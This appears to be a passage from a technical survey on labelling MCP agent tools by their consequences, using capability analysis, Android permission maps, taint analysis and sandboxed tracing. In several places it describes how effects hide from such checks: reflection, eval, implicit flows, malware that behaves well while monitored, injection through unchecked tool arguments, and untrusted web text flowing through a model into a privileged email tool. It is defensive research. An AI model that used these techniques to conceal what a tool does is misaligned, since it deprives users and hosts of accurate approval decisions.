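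Capslock assigns capabilities to standard library functions and then searches the call graph for paths to them. If a package's function calls a helper, and the helper calls `os.ReadFile`, Capslock reports the capability `FILES` for both, together with the chain of calls. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* gives the results for a project that uses the package go-git. They include `FILES`, `NETWORK` and `EXEC`. `EXEC` is the capability to run other programs, which go-git sometimes needs to run Git. The same page lists six capabilities in one small start-up function from a 2022 supply-chain attack. That function sent environment variables over the network and ran commands from a remote machine.

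Google has made Capslock's results available for public Go packages. *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, by McClintock and Dethridge, reports that 9% of packages had an indirect dependency that used Go's library for running other programs, and that less than 2% of version updates introduced a new capability.

Capslock's categories are too coarse to serve as consequence classes. `FILES` covers file operations in general, so a tool that reads a file and one that deletes it get the same result. The output can show that a tool has no path to the network, but it can't distinguish a weather lookup from a payment if both use the network. Capslock also usually examines packages, and every MCP server has to exchange messages with a client, so a report on the whole server will always contain some input or output. To label a tool, the analysis has to start from the function that the server registers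 for it.

The project lists versions of Capslock for Go, Rust and Java. The Java version reads compiled bytecode and doesn't need the source code, which would help with servers published only as compiled programs.

### Why the results are approximate

No analysis can determine exactly what every tool may do. For example, a tool might run a program and send an email when the program finishes. Determining whether this tool can send an email requires determining whether the program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs. A static analysis must therefore sometimes report effects that never happen, miss effects that do, or leave the question open.

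Capslock mostly over-reports capabilities. Google's *Caveats* gives the example of a function that reads a file only if one of its parameters is true. Capslock assumes that any block of code might run, so it assigns the capability `FILES` to every caller of this function, even one that always passes false.

#### Calls that the text doesn't identify

The call graph itself is often uncertain. Weihl (1980), in *Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis in the Presence of Pointers*, pointed out that a simple scan of the program text can't produce it if variables can hold procedures, as they can in Python. For example, a tool may look up its next step with `ACTIONS[name](ticket)`, where `ACTIONS` is a dictionary of functions. A method call such as `log.write(...)` raises the same difficulty because the function that runs depends on the type of `log` (*dynamic dispatch*). A sound analysis has to include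 every function that might run and combine their effects.

With *reflection*, a program chooses functions or types by name while it runs. The Python expression `getattr(client, action)(ticket_id)` calls whichever method of `client` has the name stored in `action`. If the client has a `delete` method, a sound analysis must treat it as a possible call unless it can prove that `action` is never `"delete"`. A tool's input schema could help if it restricts `action` to a short list of values. `eval` is even harder to analyze because it runs a string as code, and the string can contain anything.

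*Defensive Capability Analysis for JavaScript Libraries* (Xu and Møller, 2026) shows how well such code can hide an effect. A popular JavaScript package rebuilds objects from stored data by looking up a name from the data among JavaScript's global objects, one of which creates new functions from text. In the paper's example, an attacker puts a crafted string into a settings file and passes it to this package, which returns a function that deletes files. The attacker's code then passes that function to a second package, which calls it. Nothing in the attacker's code refers to deletion, and neither package is malicious.

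#### Code that the analysis can't read

According to Xu and Møller, most tools for detecting malicious JavaScript packages ignore dependencies. But of the ordinary packages that used any capability, only 57.1% used one in their own code, and the rest got all of theirs from dependencies. An analysis of tool handlers that covered only the handlers' own files would similarly miss a large share of effects.

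Even a complete set of dependencies may contain compiled code. Many Python packages are partly written in C, which an analysis of Python code can't follow. According to Google's documentation, Capslock can't analyse C or assembly code either, and its results also depend on the operating system the package is built for.

Some programs also run text, such as a database statement, as a second program. `execute_sql` receives this text only when it is called. An analysis could read a fixed string such as `SELECT name FROM customers` and establish that it only reads data. If the tool inserts an argument into the string, the analysis has to consider every statement that could result. The same is true of shell commands, but their effects can't be determined from shell syntax alone because a command can start almost any program on the machine.

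### When a sound analysis returns "anything"

At each of these points, a sound analysis has to assume the worst that the unknown code could do. For a string passed to `eval`, that is "anything". The equation takes a union, and a union that contains "anything" is "anything", so one such call deep inside a library can give that result for every tool whose code might reach it. The host would have to class all of these tools as destructive.

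When Capslock can't tell what code might do, it reports the reason instead of listing every capability. It has separate categories for running other programs, unsafe memory access, calls into C and uses of reflection that it can't follow, so a person can look at the reason and decide. But Google says that Capslock gives no warning of errors caused by parts of a program changing the same variable at the same time, which can lead to arbitrary behaviour. The documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go packages, describes a setting that suppresses the `UNANALYZED` category. A host that wanted to infer labels would be wise to keep this category, because without it a tool with unexamined code could look as safe as one that the analysis had fully checked.

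Xu and Møller measured the trade-offs of sound analysis in JavaScript, the language of the npm servers in Afsar's census, although they studied libraries in general rather than MCP servers. Their table divides capabilities more finely than Capslock's and separates reading files from writing them. The analysis follows only objects that can lead to a capability, such as JavaScript's file module. When it can no longer track such an object, for instance because the program passes it to another function, it reports every capability the object could provide. They call these reports *indirect*, while *direct* reports identify the line where the code uses the capability.

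They checked 540 reports by hand, with a language model's first assessment to start from, to measure *precision*, the share of reported uses that can really happen:

| Capability | Direct reports | Indirect reports |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 100% | 90% |
| Running other programs | 100% | 90% |
| Network | 100% | 20% |
| Running text as code | 100% | 10% |
| Loading modules chosen at run time | 95% | 0% |

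The combined precision was 70.2%, compared with 42.4% for a simpler analysis that matched patterns in the code without following objects. Each cell of the sample had only 20 reports, so the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the columns is too large to be chance. Many false reports come from programs that pass JavaScript's global object to a function. This object gives access to nearly everything, but most functions that receive it use it harmlessly.

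Even with all these extra reports, a few JavaScript features would defeat the analysis. Covering them would have produced many more false reports, so Xu and Møller block them while the program runs. When they turned this protection on for the tests of 3,682 code repositories, it rejected tests in 67. On 1,311 malicious packages, the analysis found a capability in all but two, and the protection blocked those two. Because the protection must be on, a host can rely on the guarantee only if it controls how the server runs.

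At least 72.9% of the packages, counting each one once, used no sensitive capability, which is their most encouraging result for labelling. The analysis finished within 20 seconds for 99% of packages. Analysing a tool this way could therefore quickly rule out sensitive capabilities in much of the code it depends on, leaving less to examine closely.

Many practical tools ignore the calls they can't resolve, which can avoid most false reports. For labels, this is the more dangerous choice, because each call missing from the call graph also removes all the effects below it, and a single missing call may be the one that sends the email. Even a call graph with high *recall*, the share of real calls that it contains, can produce a wrong label if the missing calls are the unusual ones, such as calls to functions that the program looks up by name. These are also the hardest calls to find.

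### The analysis of resolve_ticket

The helpdesk tool `resolve_ticket` is simple enough to analyse by hand. The `@mcp.tool` decorator registers the function with the server, so the analysis starts with that function. It calls `record`, `requests.post` and `raise_for_status`. `record` calls `open`, and calls `write` on the file that `open` returns. The rest of the code only builds new strings and a new dictionary, which are either discarded or returned to the caller.

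| Function | Direct effects | Effects after adding those of its callees |
|---|---|---|
| `record` | Appends `line` to `agent.log` | The same |
| `resolve_ticket` | Sends `note` in a POST request to an address that begins with `HELPDESK` | Sends the request and appends "resolved" and the ticket number to `agent.log` |

Neither function is recursive, so the analysis needs only one pass. In the second row, it replaces the parameter `line` with the text that `resolve_ticket` passes to `record`.

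To get from these effects to a class, the table of library calls gives each effect *i* a mildest and a most severe possible class. If the list of effects is complete and each of them really occurs, then

$$\max_i\, \text{mildest}_i \;\le\; \text{class}(t) \;\le\; \max_i\, \text{severest}_i$$

A sound analysis is enough to establish the upper limit, but the lower limit also needs evidence that the effects are real, which a sound analysis doesn't provide in general. Here that evidence is easy to check because the call to `record` is the first statement and is unconditional.

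The file append can only be a write. The network request could be anything from a read to a destructive act, since the code doesn't show what the helpdesk service does with the note. `resolve_ticket` is therefore either write or destructive. The tool's annotations correspond to write, which is consistent with this result, whereas `readOnlyHint: true` would have contradicted it.

The lower limit comes entirely from the log line, the least important thing the tool does. A tool that only looked up tickets would also be classified as at least a write if it used the same `record` function. The host could exempt log files, much as Sălcianu and Rinard accepted changes to stored hash codes. But then the analysis could no longer rule out that `resolve_ticket` is only a read, because some services use POST requests for searches.

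A cautious host would take the upper limit and ask the user before every call. This is right for `resolve_ticket`, but the host would also ask before calling a tool that posted a search query to the helpdesk and changed nothing, because the code of both tools shows only that data goes to another company's machine.

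## How Android app code was mapped to required permissions

On Android, researchers could extract much of the table mapping library calls to effects from the system, rather than writing it all by hand. An Android app needs a *permission* for each kind of sensitive operation, such as reading contacts or sending a text message. The developer lists the app's permissions in its manifest file, and the system checks for the right one when the app makes a protected call.

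Android also graded permissions roughly by how much harm they could allow. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes three threat levels for the 134 permissions in Android 2.2. Normal permissions protect calls that could annoy users but not harm them, such as changing the wallpaper. Dangerous permissions protect calls that can spend money or gather private information. The highest level covers powers such as deleting application packages, and in practice only pre-installed apps can hold these permissions. Anyone who knew which permission a call required could therefore look up how serious the call was.

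The difficulty was finding out which permission each call required. Android's documentation listed permissions for only 78 methods, and tests by Felt and colleagues contradicted it for six of them. Android had no central policy to consult instead, because its programmers had placed the permission checks throughout the system's code.

### Stowaway: calling the API and logging the checks

When an app makes a protected call, library code inside the app usually forwards the request to a separate system process, which checks the permission before it acts. Felt and colleagues modified Android 2.2 to log every such check and then tried to call every method in the API.

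The researchers started with Randoop, a program that generates tests. It keeps a pool of values, picks a method, calls it with arguments from the pool, and adds the result to the pool for later calls. Randoop got 60% of the API's 16,732 methods to run without an error, but it needed help with many others. For example, a test can obtain the object that manages Wi-Fi only by passing the exact string `"wifi"` to another method, so they added such strings to the pool. They also wrote a second generator, whose tests a person could edit when they failed. This raised coverage to 85%.

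The log still contained errors. Some permission checks ran late and appeared under the next call, and others depended on the arguments or the order of calls. So the researchers ran each test with and without the permission. If a call raises a security error without the permission and succeeds with it, the entry in the map is correct.

The finished map listed 1,259 calls with permission checks, sixteen times as many as the documentation did. But a method counted as covered once it had run without an error, even if the test had reached only one of its branches, so the map could miss permission checks on the others.

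### PScout: searching backwards from the checks

Much of the manual work behind this map would have to be repeated for every new version of Android. To avoid this, Au, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *PScout*, analysed the system's code without running it. PScout works in three steps:

1. It finds the permission checks. Many are calls to a function named `checkPermission`, while others guard messages between apps or shared databases such as the contacts.
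2. It builds a call graph of the whole system, with extra arrows where one process calls another.
3. It follows the arrows backwards from each check and records the methods through which an app can reach it. If this reveals more checks, it repeats the search.

PScout took 33 hours to analyze Android 4.0's 3.4 million lines of code on a computer with 4 GB of memory. For Android 2.2, it found 17,218 *mappings*, each pairing a call with a permission. Only 467 of them involved documented calls.

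Au and colleagues had no complete list to check these mappings against, so they used the permissions that the developers of 1,260 apps had declared. These apps used 292 of the mappings. In 31 cases, no app that used the call had declared the permission. Stowaway's tests had confirmed seven of the 31, and the researchers could explain another four by reading the code, which left at most 20 wrong mappings (7%). This is a good result, but the check covered less than 2% of the map, and only calls that real apps make. The error rate among the thousands of undocumented calls could be quite different.

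### Axplorer: one-thirtieth as many mappings

For Android 4.1.1, PScout's map had grown to 32,304 mappings. *On Demystifying the Android Application Framework* (Backes, Bugiel and colleagues, 2016) reports only 1,012 for the same version using its tool Axplorer, even though Axplorer included the highest threat level, which PScout leaves out.

Much of the gap comes from how the two tools count methods. Android uses several classes to represent the same call as it passes from the app to the system, and PScout listed some methods up to five times. It also listed internal methods that apps can't call. Axplorer searches forwards from the methods that apps can reach, so it counts each of them once.

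The two tools also produced different results because they analyzed the code differently, mainly in how they handled messages. For example, the methods that turn Android's Bluetooth service on and off both send a message to the same handler, which runs different code depending on a number in the message. An analysis that ignores the number has to assume that either method can trigger everything in the handler, so it lists every permission checked there as required by both. Axplorer traces the number back to the sender and follows only the matching branch. It could fully resolve about 76% of messages.

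PScout assigned three or more permissions to 58 documented methods, while Axplorer assigned that many to only four. Backes and colleagues checked these methods by hand and found that none needed more than three permissions, although PScout had assigned as many as seven.

Some MCP servers are structured similarly, with one function that receives every `tools/call` request and picks a branch by the tool's name. An analysis that doesn't track which name leads to which branch will give every tool on the server the class of the most dangerous one.

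### Arcade and DynaMo: conditions and cross-checks

These maps gave each call a fixed set of permissions, but some calls accept either of two permissions or require one only for certain arguments. Arcade, the tool behind *Precise Android API Protection Mapping*, added such conditions. *Bringing Balance to the Force* (Dawoud and Bugiel, 2021) illustrates them with a simplified version of a method called `addClient`. The system may call it freely, and an app may call it for the user profile it runs in. Any other call needs the permission `INTERACT_ACROSS_USERS`. A map without these conditions would list this permission for every app that calls the method.

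Dawoud and Bugiel returned to running the code with their tool, DynaMo, which calls a method from an app without privileges and notes which permission check fails. It then makes the system behave as if the app had that permission and calls the method again, repeating this until no checks fail. It also runs the test while posing as other users and as the system itself.

They compared the results with Arcade's for Android 6.0.1. The two maps had 951 methods in common:

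| Result of the comparison | Methods |
|---|---|
| Both maps agree exactly | 724 |
| DynaMo found additional checks | 101 |
| Arcade was wrong | 30 |
| DynaMo missed something | 73 |
| Unresolved after reading the code | 23 |

Another 343 methods appeared only in DynaMo's map and 247 only in Arcade's. Most of these gaps arose because Arcade's developers had left out the files for some services, including Wi-Fi, and because DynaMo had missed services that an app can obtain only through other services.

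An Android service can temporarily replace the caller's identity with its own, after which permission checks normally succeed. Arcade therefore stopped its analysis at the replacement, following the same reasoning as PScout. But the method that returns Wi-Fi scan results saves the caller's identity before replacing it, then checks the permission against the saved copy, so Arcade missed the check. After hearing of the findings, Arcade's developers fixed some of its errors and published an updated map.

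Android's documentation still had gaps and errors a decade after Stowaway. Dawoud and Bugiel tested 439 methods in Android 10 and found that the documented permission information was incomplete for 66 and wrong for nine.

### What the maps showed about apps

Felt and colleagues built their map to find apps that request permissions they don't need. The second part of Stowaway takes a compiled app, lists its API calls, looks up the permissions they require and compares these with the permissions requested in the app's manifest.

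The researchers collected 964 apps, used 24 to test and tune Stowaway, and analysed the other 940. They checked 40 of the 940 by hand. Stowaway had flagged 18 of the 40 for requesting unnecessary permissions and was right about 17. Across those 18 apps it reported 42 unnecessary permissions, but three were needed. Two were needed to run a protected shell command and the third to display a web page that asked for the user's location, and the map covered neither of these uses.

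Stowaway flagged 323 of the other 900 apps (35.8%) as requesting permissions they didn't need. But 61% of the 900 made API calls by reflection, and in 105 apps Stowaway couldn't resolve some of these calls. It flagged more than half of those 105 apps, probably in part because it had missed calls that needed the permissions. It flagged 32.7% of the remaining 795 apps, or about 30% after allowing for the error rate in the manual check.

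Most of these apps requested only a few unnecessary permissions, and 56% requested just one. Developers confused permissions that had similar names, copied bad advice from message boards or left in permissions they had used for testing. Many also requested permissions for work that their apps passed to another app. Of the apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture, and only the camera app needs the permission to do that.

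These developers' instinct would often be right when assigning a consequence class, because an effect is just as serious when another program carries it out, unless that program asks the user first. A camera app effectively asks, because the user has to press the button.

Au and colleagues found that using PScout's map, which is much larger than Stowaway's, made little difference to these results. Of 1,260 apps, they found unnecessary permissions in 543 with PScout's map and 564 with Stowaway's. The counts were close because apps rarely use undocumented methods. A table of effects for agent tools could therefore probably start with the most popular library calls and still cover most tools.

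The maps also listed permissions that developers had not requested. Under PScout's map, 1,072 of the apps lacked at least one permission that their calls might need. Stowaway's map, which is based on observed permission checks, gave 924, so wrong mappings can't explain most of these cases. Some developers may have forgotten to request a permission, but others knew that their app never used a call in the way that required it. For the same reason, worst-case labels will overstate what an agent's tools can do if the analysis ignores how each tool uses a call.

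### Comparing permissions with app descriptions

Two projects used the descriptions that developers write for app stores to judge whether an app should do what it can do, such as read the user's contacts. WHYPER (2013) searched an app's description for sentences that justify a permission. In an invented example, "Share recipes with your friends" gives a reason to read the contacts without mentioning them. CHABADA (2014) looked for apps whose API use was unusual for their advertised topic, such as a weather app that sends text messages.

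Both methods test whether a user would expect a behaviour, but expected behaviour can still be irreversible. If a tool's description mentions sending payments, the permission to send them is justified, but a host should still ask before each payment. CHABADA's approach also depends on what similar apps do, so if most helpdesk tools emailed customers without mentioning it, `resolve_ticket` would look normal.

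The description of `resolve_ticket`, "Mark a support ticket as resolved", explains why the tool needs network access. A search for sentences that justify this access would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the description doesn't mention the email.

### Enforced checks as ground truth

All these maps relied on Android enforcing permissions at a finite number of places. PScout found 229 explicit checks in Android 2.2, not counting those on messages and databases. Each check names a permission, so the researchers didn't have to decide for themselves which operations were sensitive, and they could test a map entry by withholding the permission.

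Without Android's permission checks, researchers mapping code to permissions would have had to recognise sensitive operations themselves. Backes and colleagues traced the code of 35 methods by hand to see what the checks protect. They then used Axplorer to find protected operations throughout the system. About 75% of these were assignments to object fields, which are common throughout Java programs and mostly harmless.

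Even on Android, the ground truth is incomplete because no authoritative list of permission requirements exists, as Au and colleagues and Dawoud and Bugiel point out. A test can prove only that a particular call requires a permission. Researchers also had trouble comparing their tests. *Towards a Principled Approach for Dynamic Analysis of Android's Middleware* (2021) argues that dynamic methods lacked a common foundation, which prevented others from reproducing or reusing the results.

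The permissions a method requires can also change even when its effect stays the same. In Android 2.3, the method that searches for nearby Bluetooth devices began to require a second permission because it first checked whether Bluetooth was on.

Most agent tools don't run behind permission checks like Android's. A local MCP server normally runs as a process with the user's rights, so the operating system lets it delete any file the user could delete, without checking for a "delete files" permission. A remote service may check what an access token allows, but outsiders usually can't read its code or log its checks. They could still use the Android method of testing with and without a permission, by making the same call with a token that has the permission and one that lacks it, on an account where mistakes do no harm.

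People downloaded PScout's maps more than 60,000 times, according to the University of Toronto, where PScout originated. One group could similarly maintain a shared table of library calls and their effects for everyone who labels tools, though any errors in the table would affect everyone who used it.

Even a perfect permission map would not have shown that `resolve_ticket` causes an email to be sent. An Android app doing the same work could write the log to its own files without any permission. To send the note, it would need only internet permission, which a weather app also needs.

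## Tracing where a tool sends data

Knowing that a tool has internet access tells a host little, because what matters is what the tool sends. These two constructed tools belong to a note-taking app:

```python
def back_up(path):
    text = open(path).read()
    message = {"app": "notes", "body": shorten(text)}
    requests.post(SERVER, json=message)

def check_for_update(path):
    version = open(path).read()
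    latest = requests.post(SERVER, json={"app": "notes"}).text
    return latest != version
```

Both functions read a file and make a POST request to the same server, so a side-effect analysis lists the same effects for both. But `back_up` sends the user's notes, while `check_for_update` sends only the app's name. To tell them apart, an analysis has to track whether the file's contents reach the request.

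### Following marks through a program

*Taint analysis* does this by marking data. It needs a list of *sources*, where sensitive data enters the program, and a list of *sinks*, where data leaves. The analysis marks whatever comes from a source, copies the mark when the program copies the data or computes something from it, and reports any mark that reaches a sink. In `back_up`, it works like this:

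| Code | What the analysis does |
|---|---|
| `open(path).read()` | Marks the result, because reading a file is a source |
| `text = ...` | Copies the mark to `text` |
| `shorten(text)` | Copies the mark to the function's parameter, follows it through the function, and marks the result |
| `{"body": ...}` | Marks the `body` field of `message` |
| `requests.post(..., json=message)` | Reports a flow, because the request is a sink |

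In `check_for_update`, the variable `version` carries a mark, but nothing in the request does, so the analysis doesn't report a flow to the server.

A *sanitiser* is an operation that makes data safe, and the analysis removes the mark there. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, express the whole search as a problem about a graph. Its nodes are the program's expressions and statements, and its edges *E* are the ways in which one can influence another. The analysis looks for a path $v_1, \dots, v_k$ such that

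$$v_1 \in \text{Sources}, \quad v_k \in \text{Sinks}, \quad (v_i, v_{i+1}) \in E, \quad \text{no } v_i \in \text{Sanitisers}$$

The same search can also show whether a caller controls a dangerous operation. The sources are then the tool's arguments, and the sinks are operations such as running a command. Which sanitisers count depends on the danger. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), an analysis of MCP servers, treats escaping special characters as protection for shell commands and validating the address as protection for web requests, but neither would keep a password secret.

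It's also easy to trust a sanitiser too much. Shi and colleagues describe a tool that converts web pages to text, which attackers could use to fetch pages from the server's own private network. A contributor added a check for private addresses, but a user pointed out that the check was minimal and attackers could still get around it. An analysis that removed the mark at this check would have wrongly classified the tool as safe.

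### FlowDroid and tracking at run time

Researchers refined much of this method on Android apps. *FlowDroid* (Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an app that reads a password when the screen restarts, stores it in an object with the user's name, and sends it by text message when the user presses a button. Before sending the password, the app adds an underscore after every character.

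To find this flow, FlowDroid has to allow for Android restarting the screen before the user presses the button, although no line of the app's code connects the two events. It therefore generates an artificial main function in which the app's components and event handlers can run in any order that Android permits. It also tracks the fields of an object separately, so marking the password doesn't also mark the name. When it marks an object's field, it searches backwards through the code for other references to the same object, because the app may use one of them at the sink.

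Arzt and colleagues tested FlowDroid on DroidBench, a collection of small test apps they wrote themselves. FlowDroid found 93% of the leaks, and 86% of its reports were correct. Real apps are larger and messier, so FlowDroid is probably less accurate on other code.

TaintDroid (2010), by contrast, was a modified version of Android that marked data while apps ran and checked for the marks when data left the phone. Tracking data this way reveals actual values and destinations, with no need to guess which function a call will reach. But it covers only what happens in a particular run. Arzt and colleagues point out that such testing needs many runs to cover an app's code, and that malware can detect a monitor and avoid malicious actions while it is active.

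The static approach has an advantage for labeling a tool because it covers calls that nobody has made yet. A host could still use run-time tracking to stop individual requests that contain marked data.

### Flows that copy nothing

Data can also leave without the program copying it. This code never puts the note into a request:

```python
if "refund" in note:
    requests.post(SERVER, json={"code": 1})
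else:
    requests.post(SERVER, json={"code": 0})
```

Whoever runs the server can still learn whether the note mentions a refund. This is an *implicit flow*, in which data affects what the program does but isn't included in what it sends. By repeating such tests, a program can transmit an entire secret.

An analysis could catch this by marking everything that happens inside a branch whose condition depends on marked data. But ordinary programs constantly test their inputs. If a tool checked that a note wasn't empty before contacting the server, the analysis would report a leak of the note even if the request contained nothing from it. Arzt and colleagues instead assumed that attackers don't use implicit flows, which they considered reasonable given the malware of the time. A host that suspects a tool's author of hiding something should be more careful about this assumption.

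### Where the lists of sources and sinks come from

Taint analysis can miss an obvious leak if the sink isn't on its list. The oldest way to make such a list is by hand. CodeQL, GitHub's widely used analysis tool, includes handwritten entries for more than 360 popular Java library modules. But Li and colleagues found that it detected only 27 of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, and they attribute many of the failures to missing entries.

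Machine learning can extend a handwritten list. SuSi (2014) learned from Android methods that people had classified as sources, sinks or neither, and then classified the rest. Seldon, by Chibotaru and colleagues (2019), treats the choice of labels as a linear optimisation problem, so it can handle more code than MERLIN, an earlier probabilistic method. Li and colleagues object that Seldon and MERLIN have to analyse the code of third-party libraries, which takes a lot of computation.

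Li and colleagues' own system, IRIS, asks a language model instead, in four steps:

1. It lists the library calls and function parameters in a project.
2. A language model labels them as sources or sinks for one type of vulnerability. One such label states that the first argument of Java's `Runtime.exec` is a sink, because the program runs it as a command.
3. CodeQL searches for paths between them.
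4. The language model reads the code around each path and discards those it considers harmless.

In one library, a user's input ended up in an error message, and another library ran part of that message as code. CodeQL had no entry for the method that did this, but the language model identified it as a sink. The search then found eight paths, and the model discarded five as false.

With GPT-4, IRIS found 55 of the 120 vulnerabilities, twice as many as CodeQL alone. On average, 84.82% of its reports were false, about five percentage points lower than CodeQL's rate. Newer models may do considerably better. Each project in the test had only one confirmed vulnerability, so some of the "false" reports may be real but unconfirmed problems. These results measure the complete system, so they don't show how often the model labelled a source or sink correctly, which anyone borrowing the labels for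 agent tools would need to know.

Researchers have since extended the approach with language models. According to the overview in *Rise From The Ashes* (2026), LATTE uses them to guide taint analysis of compiled programs, and other systems have them write the analysis queries. LATTE could help with servers whose source code isn't available.

An analysis also needs rules for which library calls pass marks along. If a program puts a password into a Java `HashMap` and takes it out again, the password must still be marked. *DAINFER+* (Masoudian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) infers such rules from library documentation by comparing each method's description with standard definitions of reading, writing, inserting and deleting. It achieved more than 82% recall and 85% precision. Language models trained on code reached 94% precision but at most 75% recall.

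One error the language models make is to identify that `Stack.pop` removes an item from a stack but omit that it also returns the item. The analysis then stops tracking the item and can miss a leak.

### Taint analyses of MCP servers

General-purpose code analyzers do poorly on MCP servers partly because they don't identify where each tool's code begins. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested CodeQL on 32 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities. CodeQL found one, while their own system, MCP-BiFlow, found 30. MCP-BiFlow first identifies the function that handles each tool's calls, even when a server routes all calls through one shared handler, and then treats only that tool's arguments as sources.

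They ran it on 15,452 servers and reviewed the results by hand. It produced 549 groups of suspicious paths, and they confirmed 118 of these as vulnerabilities, in 87 servers. The share confirmed isn't a fair measure of precision, because they designed the search to miss little and then confirmed only cases clear enough to disclose. Of the 216 groups they rejected in a first review, they rejected 122 because the user's input didn't control where a request went, and another 53 because the address was fixed or came from the server's settings.

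One confirmed case shows how these data paths can change a tool's label. A text-editing tool has a `view` command that appears only to read. When given a directory, it lists the contents by inserting the path into a shell command, after checking only that the path is absolute. A caller can therefore run any command on the machine by adding it to the path. A tool is classed by the worst that any of its arguments can do, so this one is destructive even when used only for viewing. Shi and colleagues found that 81% of the 53 MCP server vulnerabilities they collected involved untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation, as this one does.

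MCP-BiFlow also searches in the other direction, for outside content that reaches a tool's result. Such a search could help check `openWorldHint`, which warns a host that a result may contain untrusted text.

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for private data that leaves a tool. It also treats the tool's return value as a sink, a point where data can leave, which ordinary analyses ignore. Whatever a tool returns goes to the model, which often runs on another company's machines, so a tool can disclose a password without making any network request. Error messages can disclose data in the same way.

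Their system flagged 1,317 of 10,655 servers (12.4%). They checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192. They also report seeing no missed leaks, but a sample of flagged servers can't reveal leaks in unflagged ones. Most of the findings concern logging. The rule for printing or logging secrets matched 1,110 servers, while the rules for data that flows to a web request or a tool's result matched only 43 and 10. Those last two groups would be the most relevant to a host deciding which calls need approval.

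### AgentFlow and paths through the model

Taint analysis of one tool stops when the tool returns its result, but the data may travel further. A model can read a web page with one tool and copy text from it into an email with another, and no assignment in any program connects the page to the email.

AgentFlow (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reads a program and builds a graph of its agents, prompts, tools, shared memory and approval rules. It then searches for paths from prompts to the arguments of privileged tools. It assumes that any transfer the program allows may happen, rather than trying to predict what the model will do. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand work over to a second agent, which can send email.

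Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub that use one of five popular agent frameworks. AgentFlow found such paths in 238 of them (4.4%), with 4,357 findings in total. The paths led to tools that send data outside in 129 projects, to file access in 74, to database queries in 42, and to running commands or code in 41. Some projects are counted in more than one group.

Two of the researchers then read the source code behind 100 of the findings and confirmed 73. The other 27 were false for these reasons:

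| Reason | Findings |
|---|---|
| The tool only read local files, without writing or deleting | 13 |
| The database query only read data | 7 |
| The tool was a restricted calculator and couldn't run general code | 5 |
| Other | 2 |

AgentFlow traced the data correctly in the first three groups, which make up 98 of the 100 findings, but in 25 of these it was wrong about what the tool did with the data. In 20 of those 25, it treated reads as dangerous operations, a familiar kind of over-labelling for consequence classes. Wang and colleagues suggest distinguishing the modes in which a program opens a file, which a table of library calls can do.

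The researchers also inspected 100 agents that had privileged tools but no AgentFlow findings, and discovered nine missed risks. The causes included tools attached at runtime and custom wrappers around commands. Agents without findings may far outnumber those with findings, in which case AgentFlow could be missing a large share of risky agents.

AgentFlow relies on a judgement about what each tool does, without examining the tools' code. An agent with `resolve_ticket` would therefore cause concern only if someone had already identified that tool as one that sends data. Wang and colleagues suggest combining their graph with an analysis of the tools' code.

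### The note in resolve_ticket

With the arguments of `resolve_ticket` and the helpdesk's reply as sources, taint analysis gives these results:

| Data | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| `note` | The body of the request to the helpdesk |
| `ticket_id` | The address of that request, the log file and the returned text |
| The helpdesk's reply | The text of an error message, if the request fails |

The side-effect analysis already showed that the note goes to the helpdesk and the ticket number to the log. Taint analysis also shows that the note goes nowhere else. The code doesn't show the actual destination because `HELPDESK` is a setting, so someone has to look up its value on the machine where the server runs.

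The tool also inserts `ticket_id` into the request's address without checking it, and the input schema accepts any string. If the model supplied `4711/delete?` as the ticket number, the server would send its request to `/tickets/4711/delete`, and the rest of the original address would become a harmless query. If the helpdesk has an operation at that address, the tool could delete a ticket. This doesn't change the tool's true class, because the tool is already destructive, but the same mistake would raise the class of a milder tool. Accepting only digits in `ticket_id` would prevent this.

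Taint analysis still can't narrow the class to a single value. A host could decide that sending any text written by the model to another company counts as destructive, since sending it can't be undone. That rule gives the right class for `resolve_ticket`, but it also classifies every web search as destructive. Taint analysis also couldn't replace the list of effects, because a tool that empties a database without taking any arguments may have no marked data.

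### Intended and hidden flows

Yan and colleagues describe a server that reads a key for the Brave search service from its settings and puts it in the header of a web request. They count this as a privacy leak because the key leaves the machine. But a search service normally needs the key to recognise its customer, so if the request goes to Brave, the tool is doing what its user set it up to do. The source, the path and the type of sink would be the same if the code sent the key to a stranger.

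The difference depends on who owns the destination and what the user agreed to, and the data flow alone doesn't show either. Arzt and colleagues therefore leave it to an analyst or another program to decide whether a flow breaks a policy. A host could compare the destination with a list of services the user has approved, or compare the flow with the tool's description. The list would catch a tool that sends a key to an unapproved service, but not one that hides the key in a message to an approved service.

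When a host asks the user for approval, it can show which data the tool will send and where, so it doesn't always have to determine whether the flow is intended. For `resolve_ticket`, the host could warn the user that the note will go to the helpdesk company's server, which isn't clear from the tool's description.

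## Running tools in a sandbox and recording what they do

Static analysis has to work out what a tool's code might do. The alternative is to run the tool and record what it does. Even when an analysis loses track of a call, any file that the call deletes still disappears from the disk and any request still leaves the machine, and a recorder can log both. The method has five steps:

1. Start the server in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where its changes do no harm.
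2. Generate arguments from the tool's input schema.
3. Call the tool and record its activity.
4. Compare the state before the call with the state after it.
5. Map the differences to a consequence class.

Running a tool and recording what it does works in any programming language. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. Matching patterns in the source code flagged the two Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because the matcher didn't support JavaScript. Monitoring the servers as they ran flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages, so the monitor may mostly have recorded what any JavaScript server does when it starts. The test included no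 harmless servers, so it didn't measure the false alarm rate.

### What each recorder captures

A program can't open a file or contact another machine without making a *system call*, a request to the operating system. A tracer such as `strace` logs these calls with their arguments and results.

An *overlay file system* places an empty, writable layer over a read-only view of the disk. The tool's file changes all go into that layer, so after the call it contains only what the tool changed. Deleting the layer undoes those changes.

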